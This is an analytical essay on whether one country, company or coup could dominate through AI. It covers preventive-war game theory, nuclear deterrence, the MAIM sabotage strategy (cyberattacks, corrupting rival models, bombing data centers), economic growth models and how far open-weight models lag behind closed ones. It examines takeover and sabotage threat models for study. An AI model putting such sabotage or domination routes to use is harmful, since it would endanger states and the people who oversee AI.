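In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progresses gradually, as many people expect, across many projects. He assumed, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that since industrialization began, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. In the 1860s, for example, ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

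No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, and Britain tried and failed to keep its machines secret. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep secrets more easily, because it is much smaller than a national economy and has to keep them for only a few years. It could use everything others published and hoard its own discoveries.

Christiano replied that a company that hoards its technology gives up the revenue it needs for computing power and still has to buy equipment and ideas from firms that sell theirs. He thought such a company would fall behind unless it already accounted for a large fraction of the world's spending, in which case it would be more like a coalition of states than a company. Kokotajlo answered that investors might fund a secretive lab for several years, and that a government could fund one for longer by taxing the rest of the economy. Christiano agreed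 that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 60 ideas that nobody else has and its rivals gain 20 ideas a year, so it is three years ahead. If public research then makes everyone ten times faster, the rivals can gain 60 ideas in less than four months. By Kokotajlo's reckoning, the leader would need to be three years ahead at that faster speed, so its lead is now too short by a factor of ten.

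The result is different if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo compares the projects to identical cars entering a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. A three-year lead would likewise stay three years, and in a world moving ten times faster that might be enough to win. Public research is like a strong wind that speeds up both cars without adding much to the distance between them. Open release adds to public research, so this is a good argument for open release, provided that published work makes up most of the progress that matters.

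Kokotajlo no longer stands by his original argument, but he still thinks domination is possible after a gradual takeoff. He thinks that doing 30 percent of the strategically important research when takeoff began would probably be enough for one company to dominate. He also doubts the company would have to fight its government, since it might take control from inside through lobbying and activism.

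### Why a follower might attack first

A holder that is falling behind can't rely on even generous terms from the leader, because nothing stops the leader from demanding more once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon and Robert Powell have shown how it can lead to war even when both sides are rational and know each other's strength.

Suppose two holders divide a prize worth 1 each period, such as a year. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on, and the war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. The leader has a 50 percent chance of winning now and will have an 80 percent chance from the next period on.

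If the follower attacks now, it expects 0.4 per period (0.5 − 0.1). If it waits, the leader can offer it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the current period. After that, the leader could get 0.7 per period (0.8 − 0.1) by fighting, so it will never leave the follower more than 0.3 per period.

The follower's choice depends on how much it cares about the future. A discount factor of 0.95 means that it values a gain in the next period at 95 percent of the same gain now. Attacking is then worth 0.4/(1 − 0.95) = 8, while waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.95 × 0.3/(1 − 0.95) = 6.7, so it attacks. With a discount factor of 0.8, attacking is worth 2 and waiting up to 2.2, so the two sides can reach a deal. The follower prefers to attack when its discount factor is above about 0.86. Patience often helps rivals cooperate, but here it makes war more likely because a patient follower cares more about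 its weak position later.

The size of the shift matters too. In this example, the follower never has to fight, however patient it is, if the leader's chance of winning rises by no more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Those losses are 0.2, and the leader's chance rises by 0.3. If it rose only to 65 percent, the leader could always offer enough to keep the peace. Open release could therefore prevent a war by making the expected shift smaller. It is also more credible than a promise, because a developer can't take back weights that others have downloaded. But the developer can still withhold its next model, and the follower will take that into account.

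A leader might also try to prove that it wouldn't abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models by Fearon and Powell to this situation. The leader sends a signal, and the follower, which doesn't know what sort of state it faces, decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If the follower holds back, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose peace is worth 0 to the follower, a preventive conflict −20 and exploitation −100. The follower should then attack if it thinks exploitation is more than 20 percent likely, so it may have reason to attack even a leader that it thinks would probably show restraint.

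States have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear program before China's first test in 1964, and in 1969 Soviet officials sounded out the Americans about a Soviet strike. Neither country attacked. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases suggest that weak challengers are in more danger than strong ones, and that a smaller state hoping to become a pole by building its own frontier AI would be among those in more danger.

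Leaders act on what they believe AI will do, which may differ from what it can do. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, examine which factors would make an attack more likely. Discussing that research in *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) writes that when advisers explain to government officials how powerful AI may become, they help them prepare for it but may also persuade them that they must not let a rival get it first.

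*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether a faster race would be safer. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, murky period before AGI arrives, when states can only guess what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The commitment problem limits the support for Kreps's view. Better information would prevent wars that start from misjudgment, but in the example above both sides know everything and the follower still attacks.

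### Nuclear weapons as a floor

Nuclear weapons change the calculation by greatly increasing the losses from war. If each side lost 0.4 per period from war instead of 0.1, attacking would give the follower only 0.1. The leader could gain no more than 0.4 by fighting later, so it could leave the follower up to 0.6. Waiting would be better for the follower at any discount factor. A nuclear state that falls behind in AI can lose markets, allies and influence, but its nuclear weapons limit its decline because nobody can safely conquer it.

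This floor holds only if the weapons would survive a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be before a first strike is worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If I is 1 and D is 100, victory must be worth at least 102 when π is 50 percent, 910 when it is 10 percent and 10,000 when it is 1 percent. The paper argues that no such restraint applies to a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate its rival in every domain and leave it no way to retaliate. But this argument assumes that AGI can defeat a nuclear arsenal, which is the point in dispute.

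Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. The attacker would first have to disarm its rival, either by finding and destroying nearly all its weapons at once or by stopping every missile it fired in return. Nobody could rehearse either operation under real conditions. The defender could also build decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

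There are reasons to doubt Fearon's argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that other analysts fear AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers or enable missile defenses to stop every missile. Fearon's countermeasures also take time to build, and the leader might find a weakness before a rival knew it needed fixing. Still, an attacker must be nearly certain of success, since the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive. This favors Fearon's argument, at least for countries with large and varied arsenals.

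Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a state may fear for its deterrent even if Fearon is right. Brundage warns that a government could feel forced to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its weapons. AI makes such fears harder to settle because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, inspectors can't count it as they count missiles. A declining power might also hand launch decisions to machines so that a first strike couldn't prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as "dead hand", for that purpose. Automating launch decisions might protect the deterrent but make an accidental war more likely.

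Nuclear deterrence protects only a few poles. Some of the nine nuclear powers have small arsenals that a strong attacker could more easily destroy. Most other countries would have to rely on a nuclear ally, and companies have no comparable protection. Nuclear weapons also don't stop a leading power from growing until its rivals barely matter economically. Fearon worries less about war between great powers than about AI that helps small groups get weapons of mass destruction or helps outsiders subvert a society.

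### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If AI did threaten the nuclear balance, rivals might try to stop it before it was finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a strategy around this idea and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state holds back from an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

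*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* describes how a state could escalate against a rival's AI development, starting with cyberattacks, then corrupting the rival's models, and in extreme cases destroying its data centers or chip supply chain. Attacks might not be needed if the threat of them led governments to restrain their own labs. The paper suggests that this situation may be the default, since states have reason to fear both that a rival will gain an advantage and that it will lose control of its AI.

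Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, so timing is critical. According to *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, there must be some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems from appearing. If a project takes twelve weeks, a rival that notices it after eight and needs six more to prepare an effective attack will be two weeks late.

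Detection may be the weakest point of MAIM. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. Satellites can spot a huge data center, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing or whether researchers have found a much better algorithm. A government could therefore miss a real breakthrough and act too late, or mistake a harmless project for a breakthrough and attack it.

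Sabotage may also delay AI development less than it seems to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), think it could slow the most advanced projects for a while but not stop AI progress permanently. They also worry that if developers secure their systems well enough to stop cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile strikes will remain, making MAIM dangerously unstable. Mueller suggests three ways for states to avert attacks. One is to harden and hide their AI facilities so that an attack looks futile. That might protect a single project, but it would take away the mild forms of sabotage on which MAIM depends. Another is to threaten retaliation, which works poorly against attacks that nobody can trace. The third is to offer rivals inducements such as transparency or shared technology.

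Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, rejects the analogy with nuclear deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience and want the United States to prepare to withstand rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, whoever gets to AGI first. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, such preparation would make defense ready sooner instead of delaying the leader.

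Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to MAIM's critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If states will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, clear rules and better monitoring should make that temptation less dangerous. This is a good reason to manage the danger, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work, because a government may want to stop a project and still lack the information or the means to do so.

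### Two poles and many

Sabotage is most likely to preserve a balance of power when there are only two poles. Each has only one rival to watch, and if a data center fails suspiciously, the suspect is obvious. The two can also negotiate directly over which projects are too dangerous. If the AI world is bipolar, as Segal describes it, the United States and China could attempt this now.

With more poles, somebody is more likely to attack by mistake. Suppose each rival has a 5 percent chance per year of wrongly deciding that a certain project is a bid for domination. The yearly chance of a mistaken attack is then 5 percent with one rival and 37 percent with nine rivals that judge independently. The victim would also have nine suspects, and a tenth party could attack in the hope of starting a war between two others.

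A real bid for domination, on the other hand, might meet less resistance. Sabotage is risky, and each rival would prefer that someone else do it, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a saboteur loses a tenth as much by acting as each rival loses if nobody acts. A single rival will always act. If there are several and they can't coordinate, the chance that nobody acts in the symmetric equilibrium is 1 percent with two rivals and about 7.5 percent with nine. That is still low, and rivals that can coordinate could do better. Deterrence can therefore still work in a large group, and the increase in mistaken attacks is the bigger problem.

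Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein view large numbers of AIs more favorably, because in their model extra rivals make it harder for one AI to defeat all the others. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that humanity could survive several superintelligences under human control if there were only a handful and a few governments held them. These views are compatible, because more holders make conquest harder but also increase the number of people who might cause destruction by accident or on purpose.

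Openly releasing frontier models would leave saboteurs with little to attack. A state can bomb the data center where a rival is training a model, but it can't destroy every copy once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. At that point, the state could only try to stop the next model or go after the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence with nonproliferation, keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. If their strategy worked, it would preserve a balance among the few states strong enough to threaten one another, partly by limiting who else could hold the most capable AI.

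## Growth that widens a lead

A leader can outgrow its rivals even if they have nuclear weapons and good defenses. A country that produced 99 percent of the world's output could probably dominate the rest without attacking anyone. Whether a lead can get that large depends on how fast economies grow once AI does most work, and on how much of the leader's technology its rivals can copy.

### Exponential and superexponential growth

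An economy grows exponentially if it grows by the same percentage every year. Two countries that grow this way at the same rate keep their relative sizes. But if growth is superexponential, meaning the percentage itself rises over time, a lead can widen even when both countries follow the same path.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought explains why AI might cause growth that widens a lead. Today, an economy can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Davidson adds that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

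Davidson illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.01 and two isolated economies start with outputs of 2 and 1, their outputs after 40 years are 10 and 1.67, a ratio of 6. After 49 years they are 100 and 1.96, a ratio of 51. In year 50 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so some physical limit must slow its growth before then.

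The smaller economy is always exactly 50 years behind, as with Kokotajlo's cars entering a highway, but the leader grows more and more in those 50 years. Davidson gives a more realistic case. The leader starts 50 percent larger and both countries grow by 3 percent a year, so the leader is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

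One reason to expect much faster growth is that AI could greatly increase the amount of research. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labor of AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. If this continues until AI does about as much thinking as people do, research effort will start to grow far faster than it does now, enough for a century of technical progress in under ten years. But an economy also needs factories, mines and power plants, and more research helps only if someone can build the resulting inventions.

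### Trade and the 50 percent threshold

The equation treats each country as if it were alone. Countries that trade and share technology grow more like one large economy, which makes it harder for a single leader to outgrow them. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If the other countries traded among themselves, they would form a bloc three times as large as the United States that would grow faster. By the equation, the American share would be below 5 percent by the time the bloc had grown tenfold.

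Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He doubts that the United States could get there through clever bargaining, because a country that would shrink into irrelevance without trade can't demand very favorable terms. It might get there through a lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. An eightfold rise relative to everyone else's output would give the United States about 73 percent of the total, or China two thirds. A technological leader might achieve such a rise, but Britain took four centuries and never came close to half. The United States and its allies already have more than half, so the threshold is a much smaller obstacle for a bloc.

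A country with more than half of world output would still depend on others for essential goods. American chipmakers, for example, need machines from ASML and would have to rediscover much of what that company knows before they could replace those machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with 60 percent of world output would still have 60 percent afterwards, and could then outgrow the rest. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, and that the threat of separation alone might win the leader a trade deal that lets it pull ahead.

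How much damage this would do depends on how fast the economy is already growing. If output doubles every year, a country recovers from a two-thirds loss in about 19 months, but if it doubles every 30 years, as it has in recent history, recovery takes almost half a century. The losses might also be unequal. If the leader lost two thirds of its output and the others lost only one third, its share would drop from 60 percent to 43 percent, below the threshold. A supplier with a monopoly on a vital machine therefore protects plurality more than its size suggests.

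### Whether followers can copy fast enough

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader. In the 20th century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that already existed. AI companies reveal a lot even when they keep their weights private. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how performance improved when the model used more computing power to answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on answers from a model they have paid to use, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

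The leading country's own companies would spread much of its technology abroad. AI labor is most valuable in combination with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside any one country. An American AI company could earn a great deal by helping a German manufacturer convert its existing factories to making robots. The first robots would then be in Germany and would build the next ones there. Both companies would profit, but German industry would learn how to make the robots, which would reduce America's future share of world output. A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many such sales or charge foreigners for what they learned, and it would make its own people poorer in the meantime.

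Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a US-led alliance that extends its export controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries, though its members might worry that they would be excluded next. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try this. Openly releasing frontier models would undermine any such plan, so a government pursuing one would probably have to ban open release.

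In the comments, Kokotajlo replied that copying would be too slow to matter. If China's research and industry ran at 100 times normal speed, human engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as they do now to reverse-engineer a Chinese product, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also stop once AIs did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets. He had made a similar claim in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), pointing out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb.

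Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo had been picturing followers with no comparable AI, while Davidson was picturing followers whose AI was about six months behind the best. Davidson then granted that six months could be a huge lead if AI improved its own software very quickly, perhaps equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers who each think four times as fast. But he expected software progress to slow eventually and followers to get AI nearly as good as the leader's. If building the robots and factories took many more years, followers might still have time to catch up.

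Kokotajlo expects the industrial build-out to begin before software progress slows, and to go so fast that the leader has more than half of the useful economy within months. He thinks even a small country could do this if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson is less sure that factories can multiply that quickly, and he thinks companies like ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, or wait and make a deal with the follower instead.

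A single company would find it even harder to outgrow the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, a company gains a temporary monopoly on the best AI, buys $1 trillion of machines and buildings, and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in those nine months. If it doubled every year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years, even if no one else added any capital. He considers it unlikely but plausible that a company could outgrow the world, and more plausible if its AI has already gone far beyond AGI.

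### Resources in space

Economic leads based on technology should shrink once the leader runs out of things to discover, because followers can then catch up. But Davidson points out that a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources that nobody uses yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy, it would keep that share even after everyone else had the same technology.

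It is less clear that space could make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged. To increase its share, it would have to claim a disproportionate amount by arriving first, and its rivals would have good reason to stop it. Davidson leaves this open, and he deliberately ignores military intervention throughout the essay. The earlier race for industrial capacity on Earth matters more for plurality over the next few decades.

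### RAND's model of a compounding lead

Davidson's equation makes growth depend only on size. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), instead examines how a lead in technology, AI use or hardware might strengthen the leads in the other two. Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if this feedback keeps widening it and the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter.

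The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Let T be the gap in the quality of their technology, D the gap in how widely they deploy AI, H the gap in hardware and G the gap in income. Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has 100 times as much. The leader begins with a head start that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, in simplified notation, the gaps change at these rates:

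- Technology: aT + βD
- Deployment: bD + ρT − τ(D − H)
- Hardware: cH + μG

The numbers a, b and c determine how each gap changes on its own. If a is −0.14, for example, copying halves the technology gap about every five years. β is the rate at which the leader learns from using AI, and ρ is the rate at which better technology leads to wider use. The term with τ represents a shortage of chips, data centers or power, and applies only when D is greater than H. In that case H also replaces D in the first line, because the leader can't learn from AI that it has no hardware to run. μ is the rate at which extra income turns into extra hardware.

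Suppose hardware is plentiful, and a and b are both negative, so that each gap would shrink if left alone. The lead still grows if

βρ > ab

If the deployment gap is held at 1, the technology gap settles at β/|a|, where learning balances copying. That technology gap would support a deployment gap of βρ/(ab). If this is more than 1, each trip around the loop widens the lead.

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "development flywheel", β and ρ are both 0.9 and a and b are both −0.2. Learning times its reverse effect (βρ) is 0.81, which exceeds the product of the decay rates (ab), 0.04, so the lead grows without limit even though technology spreads fairly quickly. In another, the "scaling wall", AI brings little further improvement, with β at 0.05, ρ at 0.1, and a and b both at −0.25. Here βρ is 0.005, which is less than ab at 0.0625, so the lead halves about every four years.

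A hardware shortage slows the flywheel down but may not stop it. The leader can spend its higher income on data centers, use them to run more AI, learn from that and earn still more. When hardware is the limit and investment responds quickly, this loop widens the lead if

βμ > a(c + μ)

as long as c + μ is also negative. In the flywheel case μ is 0.1 and c is −0.2, which gives 0.09 against 0.02. The lead still grows, but at a rate of about 0.15 a year instead of 0.7. Because the gaps are logarithms, even this slower growth is superexponential. Each time the logarithm doubles, the leader's advantage is squared, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold.

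Publishing a model makes *a* more negative, because followers no longer have to rediscover what went into it. To stop the hardware loop in the flywheel case, *a* would have to fall below −0.9, so that copying alone halved the technology gap in about nine months or less. Open release could conceivably do this for AI software. It would not directly relieve the follower's shortage of data centers, which is why Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* warns against reading too much into DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that seemed to match the best American ones in January 2025.

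### What the simulations assume and find

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, 20 to 24 percent of runs converged and 39 to 62 percent reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. The rest diverged slowly, and the leader ended only about 30 percent richer on average. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how many runs converged.

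A 100-fold gap in 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. A difference that large is far outside historical experience, but *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) projects that by 2045, economies where AI agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce will be growing at least 25 points faster than economies that use AI only as a tool.

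Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a positive a, which means the technology lead reinforces itself because better AI speeds up research on the next AI by more than copying helps the follower. The hardware loop produced another 80 of these gaps, and the development flywheel without a hardware shortage produced only two.

These results depend heavily on the ranges. Sytsma drew a evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62.5 percent of the draws were positive. Any positive value makes the model diverge, whatever the other parameters are. Most runs were therefore bound to diverge before the simulation began. Separating the two kinds of draw is more informative than the overall percentage:

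| | Technology lead reinforces itself | Technology lead shrinks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of runs | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Runs reaching a 100-fold gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Share reaching it | about 78% | about 5% |
| Share of these that strong late denial averts | 12% | 93% |

If the other ranges are right, a 10 percent chance that a technology lead would reinforce itself implies about a 13 percent chance of an extreme gap, and a 90 percent chance implies about 70 percent. The model shows how much the chance of an extreme gap depends on whether a lead would reinforce itself, but it can't establish whether one would.

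Both ends of the range for a are doubtful. Sytsma based the upper end on Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argues that software progress alone could plausibly make AI improve faster and faster. He started from the estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and assumed that automated research would quadruple that pace. He then assumed that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which gives about 0.5.

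This calculation seems to produce a fixed advantage in growth, whereas the parameter *a* multiplies the existing gap. A leader that starts with technology twice as good and gains a fixed 0.5 per year on the logarithmic scale is about 24 times ahead after five years. If *a* is 0.5 instead, it is more than 4,000 times ahead. Sytsma acknowledges that the model's fixed rates are a simplification, and that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would run away and those that did would level off at a very large size.

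At the fastest rate of copying that Sytsma allows, 0.30 a year, a technology gap takes about 2.3 years to halve. AI models may spread much faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses figures from the AI Futures Project to model a follower that is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. These figures imply that diffusion closes the gap at a rate of roughly 0.9 to 2.8 a year, at least three times Sytsma's maximum and about enough to stop the hardware loop in the flywheel case. However, the catch-up time is an estimate and concerns only AI capability. Sytsma's technology gap covers the whole economy, where a better way of running a steelworks may take years to spread.

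### Whether a technology lead reinforces itself

AI already writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, and finds preliminary evidence that progress could then accelerate radically. The outcome depends on whether research gets harder faster than the supply of researchers grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the effective computing power available for automated researchers, and slows if the gain is less than a doubling. More efficient software matters especially because it lets the same chips run more automated researchers. If some essential tasks still need people, those people eventually limit the pace.

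Even a dramatic acceleration wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between holders. If the leader published every new model, its rivals could use the same automated researchers, and everyone would speed up together, apart from differences in hardware. The lead reinforces itself only if the leader keeps its best research AI private or has far more chips to run it on. In these growth models, open release could contribute most to plurality by giving rivals the same automated researchers, which requires publishing the AI that does the research while it is still near the frontier.

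Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop a runaway leader by acting late. In his strongest version of "full-stack denial", the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich, then hampers the leader's research, chip supply and ability to reinvest. When the technology lead reinforced itself, this prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12 percent of cases and otherwise delayed it by a little over a year on average. Acting much earlier raised the success rate to about 25 percent. When the lead depended instead on hardware and deployment, late denial nearly always worked.

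The figure is low partly because even the strongest version of the policy lowers *a* by only 0.06, which can't turn a value of 0.3 negative. Obtaining the leader's research models might lower *a* much more, but Sytsma didn't test that. His policy would also be hard to carry out, because a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would need some way to restrict the leader's chips. The Netherlands might have one, but most countries would not.

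### Why two blocs are too few

The model doesn't allow third parties to combine against the leader. Suppose the leader has 40 percent of world output and two followers have 30 percent each. The leader is ahead of either follower alone and might pull away. If the two followers shared technology and traded freely with each other, they would have 60 percent between them, and by Davidson's reasoning they would pull away instead. Sytsma acknowledges that his model omits alliances and trade in goods. Treating everyone outside the leading bloc as a single follower doesn't solve the problem, because that assumes its members have already united.

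The 100-fold gap is in income per person, so the leader's share of total output depends on its share of the population. If the blocs have equal populations, the leader ends up producing 99 percent of their combined output. A country with 1 percent of the world's people and 100 times everyone else's income would produce only about half of the world's output, which is Davidson's threshold.

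## How copying and open release close a lead

In Sytsma's growth model, whether a lead in technology shrinks or keeps growing depends largely on how fast followers copy the leader. AI developers can copy one another in several ways, and automated research would block some of them.

### The channels

The fastest way for a follower to copy a leader's model is to use its weights, if they have been published. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of a rival's model (distillation), read the rival's papers, hire its engineers, steal its weights or code, or take apart a product it has bought.

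Observers disagree about how much distillation matters. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. They attributed much of China's apparent progress to this. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* instead credits Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot published in July, to good work on data, algorithms and other known methods. American companies could slow their rivals by policing accounts if the committees are right, but that wouldn't help much if K3 is mostly Moonshot's own engineering.

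Automated research would probably reduce the spread of knowledge through hiring and publication more than through other routes. As Kokotajlo argued, engineers can't take secrets to a new employer if only the AIs have them, and a lab whose AIs do the research also has fewer scientists who want to publish. Distillation and reverse engineering require access to the product, so a lab could block them by keeping its best model for internal use. Theft might become more valuable, since a single stolen file could contain the automated researcher. Followers with their own automated researchers could also make the same discoveries faster.

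*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that each channel delivers a substitute for the leader's model at some average rate. If the channels are independent, their rates add up. Suppose a follower would succeed at a rate of 0.5 per year through its own research, 0.3 through distillation and 0.2 through theft. The total is 1 per year, so the follower waits 12 months on average. If the leader blocks distillation, the total falls to 0.7 and the average wait rises to about 17 months.

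If another company publishes comparable models after four months on average, that adds a rate of 3 per year and cuts the follower's average wait to three months. Blocking distillation would then lengthen the wait by only about a week. A leader can therefore do little to protect its lead by closing the slower channels while someone else keeps publishing.

### How far behind open models are

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to find when a closed model first matched the best open model's test score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for December 3, 2026, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

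Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. An open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it, so if open developers published a model 64 days behind the frontier every three months, users of open models would be about 110 days behind on average.

The research organization Epoch AI uses the same approach with its own index. Its *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of three months in October 2025, and by May 2026 Epoch AI put it at four months. The lag is longer in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

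In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a slightly shorter lag in cybersecurity of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's newest measurement, dated December 8 and reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that this gap has roughly held. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model from June, five months before Kimi's weights were published. Commey points out that AISI's evidence on long attacks comes from only a handful of such networks.

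*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests, but by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, on purpose or not. The secret tests are probably a better guide to how well a model will handle new problems, which is what rivals would need it to do.

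It is also unclear whether open models are catching up. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3. He didn't believe this projection, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a lab uses each new model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that seems three months behind is really six months behind. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similar abilities.

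### The same lag can mean a larger gap

As with the two economies in Davidson's example, a follower whose lag in time stays the same can still fall further behind in capability. If capability doubles at a steady pace, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

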